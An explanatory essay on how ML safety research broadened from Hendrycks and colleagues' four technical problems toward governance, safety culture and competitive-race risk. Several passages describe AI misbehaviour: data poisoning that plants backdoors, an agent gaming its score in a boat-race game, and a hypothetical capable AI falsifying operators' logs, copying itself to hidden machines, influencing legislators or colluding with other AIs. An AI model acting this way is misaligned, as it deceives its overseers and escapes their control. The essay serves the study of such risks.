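# Why machine learning safety was broadened toward societal-scale risk, and how the broadening was received

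## What the technical agenda covered and what was added to it

Machine learning (ML) safety is research that aims to make machine learning systems safer to adopt, with particular attention to harm that is rare, severe or slow to arrive. Machine learning is the kind of AI in which programmers supply examples, or a score to maximise, instead of writing out the rules a program follows. A training process then adjusts a huge set of internal numbers until the program, called a model, does well. Nobody picked the individual numbers, so it is hard to tell from them what the model will do in a situation that the training never covered.

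Three other terms recur in the debate. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Governance covers the rules and institutions, such as company policies, national laws and international agreements, that determine who may build AI, on what conditions, and who is responsible for the damage. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. For a hospital's diagnostic model, that system includes the software, the doctors who read its output, the managers who bought it and the regulator who approved it.

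In 2021 a paper by four researchers described ML safety as four technical problems. By 2024 its first author, Dan Hendrycks, had written a textbook in which those problems fill one of eight chapters. Other chapters cover safety engineering, ethics, collective action and governance. The subject had grown from the safety of models to societal-scale risk, meaning the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, whatever the cause.

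The best-known earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), set out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of an AI system. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its objective covers only removing dirt.

### The four problems of 2021

Hendrycks was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. They presented it as a revision of the 2016 list, informed by five years of hindsight and prompted by the arrival of very large models. They named four problems they thought were ready for research.

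Robustness is a model's ability to withstand external hazards, such as highly unusual events and deliberate attacks. A typical hazard is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model commit an egregious mistake. Progress was poor. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, then an undergraduate at Yale, wrote that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is one of the field's easiest tests.

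Monitoring means finding hazards, including ones hidden inside a model. Suppose an attacker uploads a few doctored images to a photo site such as Flickr, and a company later scrapes the site for training data. The company's model may then behave normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose, and then misbehave. Researchers call this a backdoor. Developers build many products on the same few models, so a backdoor in one model can affect many products. The 2021 proposal was to build backdoor detectors and test them in contests, with researchers acting as both attackers and auditors.

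Alignment, the third area, covers the difficulty of writing down human goals. Designers give a system a proxy, something measurable that roughly tracks the goal, and the system may learn to exploit the gap between the two. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent earned a high score without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Before turning to the technical difficulties, the four authors spent a paragraph on corporate incentives. They pointed out that the companies which set an AI system's goals do not always pursue the public interest, and that such incentives had led some firms to lie about cigarettes or cut corners on safety.

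The fourth problem was the setting in which people build and use AI systems. In 2021 it covered only two research topics, both applications of machine learning, but this part of the agenda later grew.

One added topic was cyberdefence. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks into the software may gain control of the AI, and some models may be dangerous if stolen. The suggested research was to train models that detect intruders, find flaws in code and eventually repair them. The other topic was improving institutional decisions. The authors drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, which are reliably engineered but came close to causing catastrophe several times during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil. Reliable AI could also lead to catastrophe if the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions. The authors therefore proposed forecasting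 tools for political leaders and military command centres, which researchers could test by having them predict pivotal historical events from earlier data. They also proposed advisory systems that would raise considerations leaders had missed. They called this approach speculative and warned that leaders might rely too heavily on the forecasts.

The fourth problem included no research on how an AI company should organise itself, what a regulator should require or how rivals might agree to slow down, which may surprise readers who know the later literature. The paper called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment and conceded that purely technical solutions have limits, but it kept to empirical ML research because most of its readers were expected to be technical ML researchers. It described its list as incomplete and suggested two possible additions, auditing tools for regulators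 and ML that helps parties cooperate, which are also ML tools. It endorsed fairness, privacy, ethics and AI policy as neighbouring fields but left them out for reasons of scope.

The fourth problem also seems to have been the easiest to drop. Hendrycks (2021) previewed the paper that October in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, written for AIhub, a website about AI research, and covered only robustness, monitoring and alignment. This is weak evidence about priorities, since a short preview has to omit something. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) judges the agenda broader than the 2016 list because it adds monitoring and systemic effects to a core of alignment and robustness.

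The first version of the paper, from September 2021, called the fourth problem "External Safety". The abstract of the revised version calls it "Systemic Safety" and describes it as reducing systemic hazards. The new name was in regular use by June 2022. The description of alignment also changed. The October 2021 preview described it as "steering ML systems", and the revised abstract describes it as reducing hazards inherent in the model.

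The older name implies that a model's surroundings lie outside the object of study, while the newer one implies that the model is part of a larger system. The 2021 text had already used the phrase "systemic safety" in its passage on the Cold War, so the idea was not entirely new. The contents also changed little at first. In June 2022, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) described systemic safety with the examples of malicious applications of AI and poor epistemics (bad collective reasoning), which are close to the two topics of 2021.

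### From research agenda to textbook

Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of forum posts by Hendrycks and Woodside, was the first open statement of a wider view. Their approach had three commitments: to borrow the working methods of ML research, to avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and to study the whole sociotechnical system, including incentives, regulation and safety culture (an organisation's attitudes and habits toward safety).

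In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that the 2021 paper addressed academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. The paper's narrow scope was evidently partly a choice about readers, and the authors' beliefs may have changed less than their publications did. This explanation came later and from an interested party, but it fits the paper's own remark about technical readers.

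*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, from June 2022, fitted the four problems into a framework that engineers use for other dangerous technologies. Hendrycks and Mazeika started from a simple equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly it affects them when they do. The multiplication sign only indicates that the three interact. A chemical plant can lower the hazard by using milder chemicals, exposure by building far from town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. For AI, robustness research lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard that the model itself poses. Systemic safety can act on all three.

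The two authors also sorted risks by scale. Some involve a single AI system, for example how it responds to an attack. Others involve the organisation that runs the system, where operators may come to ignore alarms or managers may undervalue safety. The largest risks, such as an AI arms race, affect whole societies. The 2021 agenda had concentrated on the smallest scale, and the framework made the other two a regular part of the analysis.

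In the same year, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, ran a summer programme for students. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* gives its schedule, which had five weeks on machine learning itself, followed by risk management and models of how accidents happen, and then the four problems. In August 2022, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, writing under their forum names, released a full course with *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*. The course had lectures, readings and assignments like a university course, and was for students who already knew machine learning. They made it partly because they thought most existing introductions assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk, and they did not want to assume this of ML researchers.

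The copy of the syllabus on the software index Ecosyste.ms begins with safety engineering and a unit called "A Systems View of Safety". It lists the third problem as "Control" instead of alignment. So the wider framework had moved to the front of the course, although the students and most of the content were still technical.

The audience changed in 2023. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote for the general public and noted that this was unusual for them. They also organised the subject differently, by the source of the danger:

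- malicious use, where someone sets out to do harm with AI;
- an AI race, where competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems;
- organisational risks, where accidents come out of complex systems and human error;
- rogue AIs, where people lose control of a system more intelligent than they are.

Of these, only the last is mainly about the properties of a model, and Hendrycks and colleagues described its problems as more technical than those of the others. To address this broader set of risks, they recommended legal liability for developers, safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI, and internal and external audits. Measures of this kind were outside the agenda in 2021.

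The textbook came out online in 2024, and the print edition is dated 2025. The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, described ensuring safety as "more than just a machine learning problem" and called it a societal challenge that cuts across disciplines. A free nine-week online course accompanied the book and required no technical background, whereas a course two years earlier had required a solid one.

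### How the textbook divides its space

These page counts from the publisher of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* show the change, though they are a crude measure. Each part is two pages longer than its chapters combined.

| Part | Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks (114 pages) | Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 |
| | Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 64 |
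| Safety (166 pages) | Single-Agent Safety | 61 |
| | Safety Engineering | 62 |
| | Complex Systems | 41 |
| Ethics and Society (214 pages) | Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 |
| | Collective Action Problems | 84 |
| | Governance | 49 |

Almost all of the 2021 agenda appears in the chapter on single-agent safety, meaning the safety of one AI system considered by itself. Monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety are all sections of that chapter, which takes up 61 of the book's 494 pages, or about an eighth. Systemic safety gets roughly two pages, from 169 to 171, which seems odd because it was the only one of the four problems that concerned the world outside the AI system. The most likely explanation is that the subject had become too large for one section, and that the chapters on safety engineering, collective action and governance now cover what "systemic safety" once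 referred to.

In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks matches four sources of risk to the book's chapters: malicious use to governance, the AI race to collective action, organisational risks to safety engineering, and rogue AIs to single-agent safety. He notes that the match is imperfect. Under this scheme, what was the whole of ML safety in 2021 now mainly addresses one of the four sources.

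The figures exaggerate the change in some respects. A textbook for beginners needs background that a research agenda can skip, and more than half of the part on societal-scale risks is an introduction to how AI works. The chapter on machine ethics, which is research on giving AI systems moral knowledge and behaviour, also has roots in the earlier alignment section. That section proposed teaching models about wellbeing, fairness and law, and building systems that do moral philosophy. Counting all 79 pages of the chapter as technical alignment would raise the older agenda's share to 140 pages, or 28 per cent of the book. That count is generous, since the chapter also covers inequality and market failure.

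Collective action and governance are clearer additions. Neither had a section of its own in 2021, and together they fill 133 pages of the book, more than twice the space of single-agent safety. The collective action chapter is the longest. It uses game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose) to explain how companies or states can each act sensibly and still produce an outcome none of them wanted. The governance chapter covers topics from the legal structure of AI companies to international agreements and control over the supply of computing power.

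Hendrycks leaves out many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, because, he says, other writers already cover them well. He concentrates on new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems, though the machine ethics chapter has a section on algorithmic bias. His book broadens the technical agenda mainly by adding causes of catastrophe, such as careless organisations and arms races, and much less by adding kinds of harm.

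Supporters of the broadening argue that safety is a property of whole systems of people and machines, that competition between developers erodes it, and that fixing the model can achieve only a limited amount. Some researchers object that technical alignment is the main bottleneck and that a broader label draws people and money away from it. Others, many of them in AI ethics and the social study of technology, argue that the broader field confuses safety with ethics, or that it has widened on the wrong terms.

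## The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

Accident researchers had treated safety as a property of whole systems for decades before Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika applied the idea to AI. Hendrycks and Woodside argued for it at length in the third post of Pragmatic AI Safety, and Hendrycks and Mazeika gave ML researchers a shorter version the same year. This argument is the most general reason for broadening the field because it doesn't depend on a particular forecast of what advanced AI will do.

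### The trouble with asking for direct impact

Hendrycks and Woodside use "complex system" to mean a system with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to work out by studying the parts one at a time. They add neural networks, the organisations that run them and the AI research community to standard examples such as power grids, financial markets and living cells.

Accidents in such systems seldom have a single cause. Investigators used to trace a chain of events back to a "root cause", which works well enough when each event simply triggers the next, but badly when causes feed back on one another or build up over years. Suppose an AI company releases a model with a dangerous flaw. The testers missed it because they had only three days before a launch date that a manager had promised, and nobody protested because the last four alarms had been false. An investigator could call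 any of these the root cause, and a company that fixed only that one would leave the rest in place.

The argument also applies to how researchers choose their work. People in AI safety often ask how a project directly reduces the risk of catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside consider the question well-intentioned but too narrow, because it rules out any project that can't be linked to a prevented disaster in a few steps. Hendrycks and Mazeika name many factors that such a short account leaves out, including safety culture, the cost of adding a safety feature, pressure to deliver quickly, the staff and computing power a safety team gets, the judgement of leaders, and regulation. If these factors contribute to accidents, reducing accidents requires work on them, even though nobody will be able to trace a particular averted catastrophe to that work.

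In public health, avoiding cigarettes is good advice even though smoking does not guarantee cancer and a doctor cannot be sure that a given smoker's cancer came from cigarettes. Similarly, children die less often in richer countries, though nobody can credit one child's survival to economic growth. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that researchers can establish such links with statistics, but not for AI catastrophe. Nobody can run a randomised trial on it, and an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to study the result. They therefore rely on factors that have mattered repeatedly in other dangerous industries. Most of the empirical support for their argument comes from that comparison, so its strength depends largely on whether AI resembles those industries.

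They also wrote that "reductionism is not enough". A commenter on the post thought this went too far, because scientists do break nonlinear systems into parts, using statistics, differential equations and repeated simulation, as epidemiologists do when they model an outbreak. This seems right, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that some important causes are indirect and that a test for direct effects will miss them.

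The weaker claim does not favour social measures over technical ones either. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, defends his field in a similar way. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that safety people love to ask exactly how a piece of work will lead to good outcomes, but that the future is hard to predict. He has some specific answers, but he is most convinced by the idea that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing than if they don't.

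Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise use a technical topic as their running example: anomaly detection, or software that flags unusual inputs or behaviour. It can catch failures directly. Better detectors would also make inspection cheaper and raise fewer false alarms, so operators would be less inclined to ignore the alarms. Such work is technical, but it also improves safety indirectly. The systems argument therefore supports a wider view of what counts as useful work, but justifying chapters on governance takes a further step.

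### What the authors take from Nancy Leveson

Much of the argument comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has advised on dangerous technologies in many industries. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that engineers need a new account of why accidents happen.

One of her cases is the 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia. Controllers had cleared the crew to fly toward a navigation point called Rozo, which the paper charts marked with an R. One of the pilots entered R in the flight computer and got a list of points that did not include Rozo. The pilot chose the first entry, presumably expecting it to be the nearest. The plane turned toward the wrong point and hit a mountain.

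The official investigators blamed the pilots for planning the approach badly, losing track of the terrain and failing to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. Leveson thinks the computer's design was also at fault, because it used different names from the charts and stopped showing the intermediate points along the chosen route. In later litigation, the software's manufacturer bore 17 per cent of the liability, and Leveson considers even this unusual. Investigators tend to stop once they find a person who did something unexpected, which lets everyone else avoid blame and leaves the next crew with the same confusing screen.

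Nothing on the plane had broken. Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability (a machine meets its specification) from safety (nothing terrible happens). Increasing one can even decrease the other. A water tank made of stronger material ruptures less often, but the water inside may be at much higher pressure when it does. Similarly, an AI model could do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still contribute to a disaster, because the developers specified the wrong thing or the people using it misunderstood it.

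Leveson explains accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of events. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), arranges the people and machines that keep an activity safe in layers. Legislators and regulators are at the top, followed by company managers, operations managers, and finally operators and equipment. Rules and instructions pass down, and reports of problems pass up. To place limits on the layer below, each layer needs a goal, actions it can take, information about what is happening, and a reasonably accurate model of what it controls. Many accidents happen because that model is wrong, as it was when the crew of Flight 965 misjudged where their computer was taking them.

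Hendrycks and Mazeika reprint a simplified version of this picture for AI researchers. The AI system belongs in the bottom layer, and Hendrycks and Woodside complain that much of AI safety has been limited to that layer. In 2024, risk analysts at the UK government's AI Safety Institute put the picture to practical use, starting from one of Leveson's generic diagrams when they modelled how people might lose control of AI.

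Two more of her observations bear on AI. Organisations tend to drift toward higher risk, because people relax the rules as time passes without an incident. And safety costs less when engineers design it in from the start. On the second point, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that about three quarters of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Their cautionary example is the internet, whose designers left security out of many early protocols that have needed patches ever since. If AI is similar, work on incentives and habits should begin before the most dangerous systems exist.

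### Why safety culture comes first in the ranking

In a 2020 talk, Leveson also ranked the causes, calling safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". All three authors repeat the line. Her ranking matters for the broadening because safety culture is about as far from a technical research problem as any cause on the list.

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside considered the culture of machine learning deficient. They wrote that many researchers rolled their eyes at talk of alignment, and that those who raised existential risk faced social penalties. They wanted to offer ML researchers well-defined safety tasks, with funding, prizes and ways to measure progress, rather than lecture them. They hoped this would change attitudes. They also preferred some technical problems for the habits they encourage. Building highly reliable systems requires researchers to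 think about rare failures, which they can ignore when improving average accuracy.

In *SERI MATS*, an exercise for a research training programme in which Hendrycks led a stream, Kay doubted the case for ranking safety culture first. Kay agreed that safety culture seems important but found little reason for the top place beyond Leveson's authority. Indirect factors are hard to measure, but Kay asked for at least a poll of experts or some other data. Kay also suspected that "safety culture" might be an umbrella term for other entries on the same list, such as the size of the safety team, its budget and the cost of safety mechanisms.

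The overlap may be the more serious problem. If culture includes budgets and staffing, it comes first almost by definition, and the ranking doesn't help a manager choose between them. If culture means only attitudes, the ranking needs evidence that attitudes matter more than money.

Leveson argues that employees under pressure to perform will cut corners on safety unless top managers show a strong commitment to it, because they assume that the company rewards cutting corners. Her model of a well-run programme is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after it lost the submarine USS *Thresher*. Everyone in the programme periodically watches a video about the loss, so that years without an accident do not make them careless. She also insists on a dedicated safety team, because when everyone is responsible for safety, in practice nobody may take responsibility for it. These are reasons to think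 that culture matters a great deal, but they come from case studies chosen by an advocate of the method, and they do not establish that culture matters most, let alone that it would in AI.

### When the factors multiply

Hendrycks and Woodside also claim that the causes multiply rather than add up, so a factor close to zero drags down the whole result, and a field can't make up for neglecting one factor by doing very well on another. Besides a technical solution, they mention the cost of a safe system, whether the first very powerful AI comes from a company with a strong safety culture, and whether somebody else builds an unsafe version.

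Some invented numbers show how this works. Let T be the chance that a technical solution exists, A the chance that developers adopt it if it exists, and N the chance that nobody undercuts it with an unsafe system if they do. Then:

Chance of success = T × A × N

If T is 0.9 and the other two are 0.5, the chance of success is 0.225. The table shows the effect of changing one factor, first in that case and then when a technical solution is unlikely.

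| Starting point | Change | New chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.9 (success 0.225) | Raise T to 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| T = 0.9 (success 0.225) | Raise A to 0.7 | 0.315 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.1 (success 0.025) | Raise T to 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| T = 0.1 (success 0.025) | Raise A to 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.01 |

When researchers have nearly solved the technical problem, perfecting the solution helps less than a third as much as improving its adoption. When they are far from solving it, improving adoption helps very little because there is so little to adopt. Multiplying the two factors therefore supports broadening the field in the first case and concentrating on alignment in the second, but it doesn't show which factor is the bottleneck.

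Doubling any one factor doubles the chance of success, so the practical question is which factor people can double with the fewest resources. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.2 might take thirty years of research or one good idea. A single law might raise adoption sharply, and decades of campaigning might achieve nothing.

Hendrycks and Woodside overstate their case when they write that focusing on the most important factor sets all the others to zero. A factor that safety researchers ignore still depends on what everyone else does. Companies have commercial reasons to avoid embarrassing failures, and governments regulate dangerous products without advice from AI safety researchers. If A would be 0.5 anyway, neglecting it does some harm but is not fatal. Hendrycks and Woodside would need to show that the social factors are close to zero without the field's help.

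The factors also affect one another. A cheaper safety technique raises T because it is a technical achievement, and A because it makes adoption more likely. Intense commercial competition could lower both A and N. Leveson criticises engineers who multiply failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, when one power cut or one round of cost-cutting may disable several safeguards at once. To avoid the same mistake, anyone who puts estimates into the equation has to estimate how likely each step is given the ones before it.

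### Whether the field should spread its bets

Hendrycks and Woodside conclude from the same premises that the field should back many lines of work. Nobody knows what the first very powerful AI will look like, when it will arrive or which problem will turn out to be the hardest. A field that puts everything into its favourite approach fails if that approach fails. Individuals should still specialise, since deep expertise takes years. But if researchers with similar judgements all pick the area that looks most important, they will crowd into a few areas and neglect the rest. Spreading out also reduces argument, because people with different hunches can test them.

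Their example of a failure to diversify is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. Safety researchers had put a very large share of their effort into it because they considered it the more general framework, while much of the progress in machine learning came from networks that learned from examples. Reinforcement learning has since become central to training the leading models, so the early enthusiasts look less mistaken than they did in 2022. The case for diversification still holds, because the reversal shows how badly people can guess, in either direction, which methods will matter.

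Hendrycks and Woodside also compared the field to an investor who holds many different assets, and a commenter who works on interpretability called this a mistake. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible results, and many accept a lower average return in exchange. The commenter wrote that variance probably does not matter in AI safety, because the goal is to make catastrophe less likely, so only the expected reduction in risk counts.

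Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A cautious plan is certain to reduce it to 18 per cent. A gamble has an even chance of reducing it to 15 per cent or leaving it unchanged, so the overall risk is 17.5 per cent, the average of 15 and 20. Somebody who only wants to avoid the catastrophe should therefore take the gamble, though an investor might well prefer the certain gain.

The commenter was right about the analogy, but part of the conclusion still holds. The best allocation depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. If the tenth person on a problem adds less than the first person would add on a neglected one, spreading people out reduces expected risk, and this argument does not rely on variance. Concentrating them may be better if an approach is useless until it is fully mature. If two unrelated approaches each have a 30 per cent chance of working and one success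 is enough, trying both gives a 51 per cent chance of success. Moving everyone to a single approach is better only if the extra people raise its chance above 51 per cent.

The commenter expected the returns to rise at first, since research is hard to do alone, and to fall later. A field as small as AI safety might not have reached the point where they fall. The commenter still probably agreed that a diverse portfolio is worthwhile, mainly because trying several things shows which are promising. So the two sides disagreed less about whether to diversify than about why. The reason matters because a field that diversifies to gain information should be willing to stop lines of research that prove disappointing.

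Hendrycks and Woodside also set limits on this argument. They wrote that some popular research has no bearing on existential risk, however its authors describe it, and that interactions between factors do not justify funding work on a factor unconnected to the problem.

### From chemical plants to an AI that resists control

A reader who had taken the ML safety course and then worked through Leveson's book thought that most of the book does not apply to alignment. STAMP depends on constraints, and the reader doubted that anyone could hold a very advanced AI within them. The reader also noted that the oil and gas industry takes safety seriously without having adopted Leveson's method, but still found her chapter on safety culture useful in any field. Another commenter said that engineers in dangerous industries learn from their accidents, but that a first failure with a powerful misaligned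 AI might leave no chance to learn from it.

Unlike a chemical that might leak, an AI system with aims of its own might look for the weak point in whatever its operators have built. One of the analysts who used Leveson's diagram at the AI Safety Institute has since explored this problem. In the diagram, governments control companies and companies control machines. But a capable AI could act on any layer above it, for instance by falsifying the logs its operators rely on, copying itself to computers they cannot see, or influencing legislators. Automating AI research would also leave fewer people in the company who might notice and report problems. On this view, the diagram is still useful as a map of what an AI might attack, and the people who use it need the habits of security engineers as well as those of safety engineers.

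Hendrycks and Mazeika partly anticipated this difficulty. They divide the earlier risk equation by the ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a powerful AI, that ability may be zero, which makes the risk limitless. They still see value in reliability short of perfection, and they measure it in "nines", so a success rate of 99 per cent has two nines and 99.9 per cent has three. A success probability of p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Assuming for simplicity that a permanent catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes it ten times less likely and civilisation's expected lifetime ten times longer. A risk of 1 per cent a century gives an average of a hundred centuries, and a risk of 0.1 per cent gives a thousand.

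That calculation works better for random hazards such as earthquakes than for an opponent, who may find the one case in a thousand that the safeguards miss. In their fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside accept that a powerful optimiser may exploit errors but deny that it must always succeed, because other systems can counter it. Businesses pursue profit but rarely hire assassins, because governments watch them and step in. In the same way, AI systems might check other AI systems. They admit that this would not restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others, and that the systems might collude. Their answer therefore works only if no single AI gets far ahead, and how to prevent that is an unsolved problem.

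An alignment researcher who reviewed Leveson's book suggested a more modest role for her methods. The reviewer thought they suited society, whose layers people can describe and influence, but not neural networks, or at least not yet, because researchers have no good language for a network's inner layers and few ways to control them. The reviewer kept working on intent alignment, the attempt to make an AI try to do what its operator wants, as a building block for whatever limits society eventually sets. On this view, Leveson's ideas offer much on organisations and regulation but little on how to give an AI the right goals. The broadening of safety research needs her ideas only for organisations and regulation. But a regulator's rules about an AI's behaviour are of little use if nobody can build an AI that follows them, so the technical problem remains important.

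In the online edition of the later textbook, AI Safety Book, Hendrycks calls AI safety a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort and changing strategies, not a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once. People who expect a single decisive moment with a superintelligent system will find this unsatisfying, because it assumes there will be time to adapt.

### How indirect work can lose its way

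Hendrycks and Woodside warned that, under their own proposal, research can more easily lose sight of its purpose when it is only indirectly connected to the risk it is meant to reduce, especially if the researchers do not share the original motive. Researchers may come to care about a proxy, such as a benchmark score, long after it has stopped having anything to do with catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted researchers and funders who care about existential risk to stay involved and keep the field relevant.

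Safety research can also go wrong by making AI more capable. To check for this, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring a method's effect on both a safety goal and general ability, for example accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They found that more accurate image models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a higher detection score may only reflect a more capable model. Some methods improve detection without much gain in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to pursue those.

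The check catches projects that advance capabilities, but a project can pass it and still have no effect on existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a worksheet for analysing how a paper bears on existential risk, but researchers fill it in for their own papers.

Hendrycks and Woodside want the field to stop demanding a short causal story for every project, but that demand, though crude, was one way of noticing that a project had become irrelevant. They recognize this, and write that researchers still need to understand the links between their work and its effects, even when the links are indirect. This leaves a lot to the judgement of funders. If the field includes safety culture, institutions and public attitudes, they will receive many proposals that sound relevant and have fewer simple ways to reject them.

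## The argument from competition and structural risk

Pressure from rivals differs from most other causes of accidents because a company cannot remove it by managing itself better. A company can hire more safety staff or improve its safety culture, but it can't make its competitors do the same. If caution takes time, a careful company may lose to a careless one. Researchers had worked out a mathematical version of this argument eight years before the 2021 agenda.

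### Accidents, misuse and structure

Until the late 2010s, most people who wrote about AI risk sorted it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses a working system to do harm, such as by making fake videos to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories miss a great deal, and added a structural perspective. Structural risk arises from the incentives and circumstances that a technology creates, or from the ones in which people build it.

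Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one account of the First World War, European rail timetables were so tightly interlocked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis in which many leaders were acting defensively into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, they contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

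AI could create a structural risk by weakening nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate after one, so it keeps its submarines and missiles hard to find. If better sensors and data analysis allow a rival to track them, the country's leaders may feel in a crisis that they have to fire first, before they lose the ability to fire at all. They may feel this even if the rival has no plan to attack. A war could then start even if both governments wanted only to defend themselves, no AI system made a mistake, and nobody used AI in the fighting.

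Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest identifying structural risks by asking how much the risk would fall if one person had behaved better. A more careful engineer can prevent many accidents, and a would-be attacker who loses interest is no longer a threat. When the cause is structural, the risk stays about the same because somebody else faces the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

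They also used the idea to reinterpret an apparent accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators initially blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

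This crash was still an accident, and the engineers could have left the brake on. Incompetence, ill intent and incentives often contribute to the same disaster, so structural risk is hard to separate from accidents and misuse. It is more useful to ask how incentives contributed to any given disaster than to treat structural risk as a third category, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented it as a complement to the older categories.

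They concluded that the people working on AI risk should include social scientists and historians, who study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. Within a country, legislatures and courts can change the incentives of every company at once, though regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority can do this between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. If each side reasons this way, either may begin adopting them because it suspects the other has.

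### How competition entered ML safety

Competition was already part of the case for the four technical problems. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned against relying on market incentives and regulation alone to make AI safe. They cited the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In their account, Boeing had made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, taken shortcuts on safety and put pressure on inspectors. They did not expect regulators to prevent a similar failure in AI, because strict rules usually follow a catastrophe, and lobbying or the fear of falling behind foreign rivals can block them.

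The four authors responded to this structural problem with a technical proposal. They called for a stronger safety research community rather than regulation or agreements between companies. They argued that early research would make safe systems cheaper to build, so companies would feel less pressure to take shortcuts. It would also give regulators ready-made solutions, letting them set higher, clearer and less intrusive standards.

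In the 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the AI race its own category and labelled its cause "environmental/structural". They repeated the Boeing example and added two others. Ford rushed the Pinto's development under pressure from foreign carmakers and put the petrol tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. The owners of a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, cut spending on maintenance and training as profits fell, and in 1984 a gas leak there killed thousands of people.

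Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also described a military version, in which commanders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. The commanders may accept the 10 per cent risk, even if it is a risk of human extinction. They concluded that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that people failed to cooperate and end such races.

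This argument ranks competition above any technical failure, but its industrial examples can't support so strong a claim. The examples are disasters in which competition played a part, so they show that competition can lead to disaster but not how often it does. Boeing and Airbus competed for decades while flying became much safer, because regulators, insurers and passengers all punish crashes. Whether AI companies face similar punishment is therefore at least as important as whether they compete.

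### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to calculate how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

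The teams value the possible results as follows:

| Result | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| Another team's AI works | 1 − e |
| Any team's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when μ is small, skimping can easily decide who wins.

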